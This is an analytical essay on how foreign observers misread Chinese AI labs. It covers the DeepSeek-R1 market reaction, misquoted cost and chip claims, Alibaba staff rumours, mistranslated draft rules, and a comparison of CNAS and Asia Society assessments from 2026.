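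AI risk is not a forbidden subject in China, since Xi Jinping and TC260 both discuss it. Chinese researchers' silence may therefore reflect fear of organising, a lack of interest in slowing down, or both. Too few have spoken publicly to show which matters more.

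## The reaction to DeepSeek-R1 and how outsiders judge Chinese labs

Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, and several beliefs that people abroad still hold about Chinese labs date from the end of that month. DeepSeek had published the weights and technical report for its V3 model on December 26, 2024. On January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with a paper on the training method and a licence that allowed commercial use. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

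The venture investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Many shareholders concluded that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for under $6 million, US companies were perhaps buying far more chips than they needed. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, erasing almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

The technical facts had been public in V3's report for a month by that Monday, so investors were probably reacting to the sudden attention. Their reasoning also had a gap, because cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if people use much more of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument at the time. Nvidia's shares regained most of the loss within about a month, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. DeepSeek itself later raised 156 billion yuan, partly to get more computing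 power.

### Four claims about DeepSeek

The claim that R1 cost under $6 million comes from DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for the final training run of a different model, V3. Press reports attached the figure to R1, and some compared it with US companies' entire AI budgets. DeepSeek published R1's own cost only in September 2025. Adding that to V3's cost still gives a total below $6 million, so the claim is accurate for the final runs but far too low for everything it took to build R1. High-Flyer's budget for its second computing cluster alone was about 25 times the $5.6 million estimate.

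The "side project" story came from DeepSeek's origins. Social media posts described a hedge fund that had let its staff use spare trading chips for language models. High-Flyer did pay for DeepSeek, but it had set up a separate company for the work in 2023, and researchers at the Hoover Institution later counted 223 authors on five of its papers. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still called DeepSeek a research project of its parent hedge fund. That same month, outside investors put about 31 billion yuan into the company.

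The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 secret chips changed as it spread. In November 2024, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Hopper is an Nvidia chip generation that includes the H100 as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for legal sale in China. On January 23, 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the US company Scale AI, gave the same number on television but called the chips H100s, and said DeepSeek could not discuss them because of export controls. A week later, SemiAnalysis explained that it had meant a mix of all three.

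Nobody has published proof of how many chips DeepSeek owned. V3's reported training needed only 2,048 H800s, but DeepSeek could have owned many others. US officials have since accused it of using newer, banned chips, so the suspicion that it had illegal chips is unresolved, even though the original number was misquoted.

On the day R1 came out, state television happened to show Liang Wenfeng at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, which gave some support to the belief that the state directed DeepSeek. The invitation shows that officials had noticed DeepSeek, but the success of its earlier models could explain why. Remler adds that a security company found code in DeepSeek's login page linking to the infrastructure of the state-owned China Mobile. That is a reason to worry about users' data, but it is weak evidence of who decides what DeepSeek builds. No state shareholder appeared on record until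 2026, and Liang still controls almost all the votes. Later evidence supports the weaker claim that the authorities can constrain DeepSeek when they want to.

### What each type of source can show

Each of these claims had a traceable source, and most of the damage came from people drawing conclusions that the source could not support.

| Source | Good for | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Company registries | Shareholders, capital and dates | Moonshot's Chinese entry showed Yang Zhilin with about 79% and left out the offshore investors |
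| Prospectuses | Audited revenue, losses and legal risks | Zhipu said it had not "relied on" US-controlled items, which left unclear whether it had used any |
| Technical reports | Model design and training methods | Readers took V3's final training run for the full cost |
| Model weights | Behaviour that anyone can test | A comparison of Pangu and Qwen found a similarity that unrelated models nearly matched |
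| Procurement notices | What public bodies buy | Analysts can mistake a customer's purchase for a developer's cooperation |
| Chinese business reporting | Internal disputes and staff changes | Several outlets repeated a rumour that Alibaba's chief scientist was leaving |
| Leaks | Matters that companies keep private | A leaked censorship dataset did not show who had made it |
| Official statements | Legal texts and formal positions | The Ministry of Commerce said it was unaware of travel limits on Manus's founders |

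Procurement notices need especially careful reading. Remler cites a study of Chinese military contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because 70% of the organisations that won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 did not report state ownership, he concludes that AI developers are increasingly involved in military work. But those organisations need not be model developers, and the contracts predate R1. An army unit can also download one of DeepSeek's open-weight models, or buy a server with one installed, without the company knowing.

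The leaked dataset sorted online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring", with military, social and political material as the highest priority. The dataset is good evidence that someone was using language models to find sensitive content. It was on a server linked to Baidu, but Baidu rents servers to other organisations, so the location does not establish that Baidu built the system.

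### Reports of departures at Alibaba

Staff changes are hard to check from outside, and they can move share prices. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.5% when Lin Junyang resigned in March 2026, according to NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*. Other accounts put that day's fall slightly higher. Companies therefore have a strong reason to deny reports of staff changes, whether or not the reports are true.

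Alibaba's first denial that year was narrow. Cheng (2026) reported in *Sources*, an article for the state-owned China Daily, that the company denied a collective resignation of Qwen's core team and any retreat from open source. The denial of a collective resignation could be true even though Lin and several colleagues had left, because they may not have resigned as a group.

Foreign reports made the departures look more coordinated than they were. The Decoder, citing 36Kr, wrote that Hui Binyuan and Yu Bowen had left after Lin. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits* reports that Hui resigned in January to join Meta, and that Yu left on March 2, before Lin's announcement. Caixin Global (2026) also dates Hui's exit to January, but in a timeline labelled as AI-generated, so it adds little support to Yicai's account.

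The rumour about Zhou Jingren, Alibaba's chief scientist, shows how one unconfirmed story can seem to have several sources. The technology outlet Bianews began receiving tips on June 9 that he would leave. It doubted them because everything else in the tips matched a reorganisation that Alibaba had announced the day before. Posts repeating the rumour began to spread widely late on Friday, June 12. Bianews then treated the overlap between the posts and its tips as partial support for the rumour, although both could have come from the same person.

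By Saturday morning DoNews was relaying the story from a social media account, and TMTPost cited unnamed "reports". DoNews reported that on Sunday Alibaba called the story a pure rumour and said people were organising its spread. A TMTPost columnist took the company's two days of silence as a sign that the rumour was partly true, but the weekend is a simpler explanation for the silence. Zhou is not known to have left since.

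In November an online publisher claimed that Zhou Hao, Qwen's head of post-training, had left. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reports that the Qwen team denied the claim, pointed out that the article got a character in his name wrong, and said it would sue. The error suggests carelessness but does not disprove the claim.

The June and November denials deserve more weight than the one in March. Each concerned one named person, whose new employer or public farewell could have exposed a lie within weeks. The March denial that a team left "collectively" is much harder to disprove.

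### Translations and draft rules

A mistranslation can make a company's paperwork look like a government decision. DeepSeek and MiniMax had only registered their exports, for example, but The Business Times wrote that they had won approval for them. Approval would have meant that officials had examined the models and allowed them abroad, so a foreign customer could have relied on it as a precedent for more powerful models.

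A literal translation can cause the opposite mistake. The CAC calls its chatbot registration 备案 (*bei'an*, "filing"), and a foreign developer that took the name at face value might open its service before completing the registration and be penalised.

Foreign readers also confuse the stages of Chinese lawmaking. Proposals by scholars have no legal force. Two groups of Chinese scholars have written complete drafts of an AI law, with numbered articles that look official, but the legislature has adopted neither. A ministry's draft is closer to becoming law, though officials can still change it. It is usually labeled 征求意见稿 ("draft for comment") and has a deadline for replies. A binding rule lists its issuing authority and effective date.

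Rules can change substantially between stages. The CAC's draft rules on generative AI of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final version in July required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. A foreign company that treated the draft as law could have concluded that offering a chatbot in China was impossible.

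The rules on exporting models caused similar confusion in 2026. Before the October draft, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* pointed out that there were only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from legal scholars. It advised businesses that depended on a Chinese model to keep a backup provider, which made sense whatever the outcome. When the October announcement came, its licence requirements were still a draft, but its registration duty applied immediately.

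### Two assessments from 2026

Analysts who avoid these mistakes can still reach different conclusions. The CNAS report and the Asia Society's field notes from Shanghai appeared within months of each other.

| | CNAS | Asia Society |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public tests, model documents, threat reports and procurement data | Observations at the Shanghai conference, conversations and public reports |
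| Access | A round table and interviews with dozens of experts | Unnamed people at labs and close to regulators |
| Main assumption | The party-state can use any Chinese company | Limited cooperation can work without trust |
| Conclusion | Chinese models are a serious and growing threat | China is adapting to US controls, and some cooperation is worth testing |

CNAS has the stronger evidence on how models behave. Remler describes a test in which CAISI, a US government body, asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how often their answers repeated party positions. In Chinese, R1 scored 9.3% and its May 2025 update 25.7%, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% for the US models. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the results came from the weights rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app, and other researchers can repeat the test.

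Remler goes further and claims that this alignment deepens with each new model. His evidence is too thin for that, since he compares only two versions of one model, and a later Qwen model scored about 14%. His summary and main text also disagree on whether Baidu or ByteDance is among the seven leading developers. But he was right to expect rapid progress in hacking. He wrote that Chinese models might soon work through difficult attacks with little guidance, and in July Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

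Remler's largest assumption is that "any company can function as an instrument of state power". Chinese law supports this as a statement about what officials could demand, but it does not show that they directed a particular model or caused its security flaws, which could also come from haste or weak testing. Remler also treats the inclusion of "supply chain safety" in an official list of risks as a sign that Chinese AI safety means political control. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so the phrase is less strange in Chinese than in English.

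The Asia Society's contributors could ask people about their motives, which no benchmark measures, but those people wanted something from the United States. Graylin and colleagues report that the most frequent request was to remove Chinese companies from US restriction lists. Several contacts also argued that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety, which would benefit companies that are short of chips.

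Some of what the contributors heard was wrong or garbled. They repeated a report that Tencent had outbid Meta and was buying Manus. Meta had bought Manus seven months earlier, and Tencent later became only one of several investors. The contributors were more careful about the future of open models. They noted that lab leaders' denials of government pressure conflicted with press reports, and offered three possible explanations: the labs had not been told, officials disagreed, or the planned limits were narrower than a general closure. The October draft fits the third explanation best.

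Although their conclusions differ, both assessments find that Chinese regulators concentrate on controlling information and that labs pay too little attention to misuse. Graylin also accepts the sceptics' view of Beijing's motives. The two disagree about what Washington should do. Remler considers advocates of safety cooperation wilfully ignorant of how the party uses the subject, and wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Graylin would judge an agreement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check the other. He proposes removing some companies from the US lists on a trial basis, adopting a shared vocabulary for incidents, and using tests that both countries recognise.

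Washington could carry out much of both proposals. It can test publicly downloadable models without Beijing's consent and could still agree with Beijing on how to report accidents. The proposals conflict mainly over the restriction lists, because removing a company from them could give it access to technology that Remler wants to deny it.
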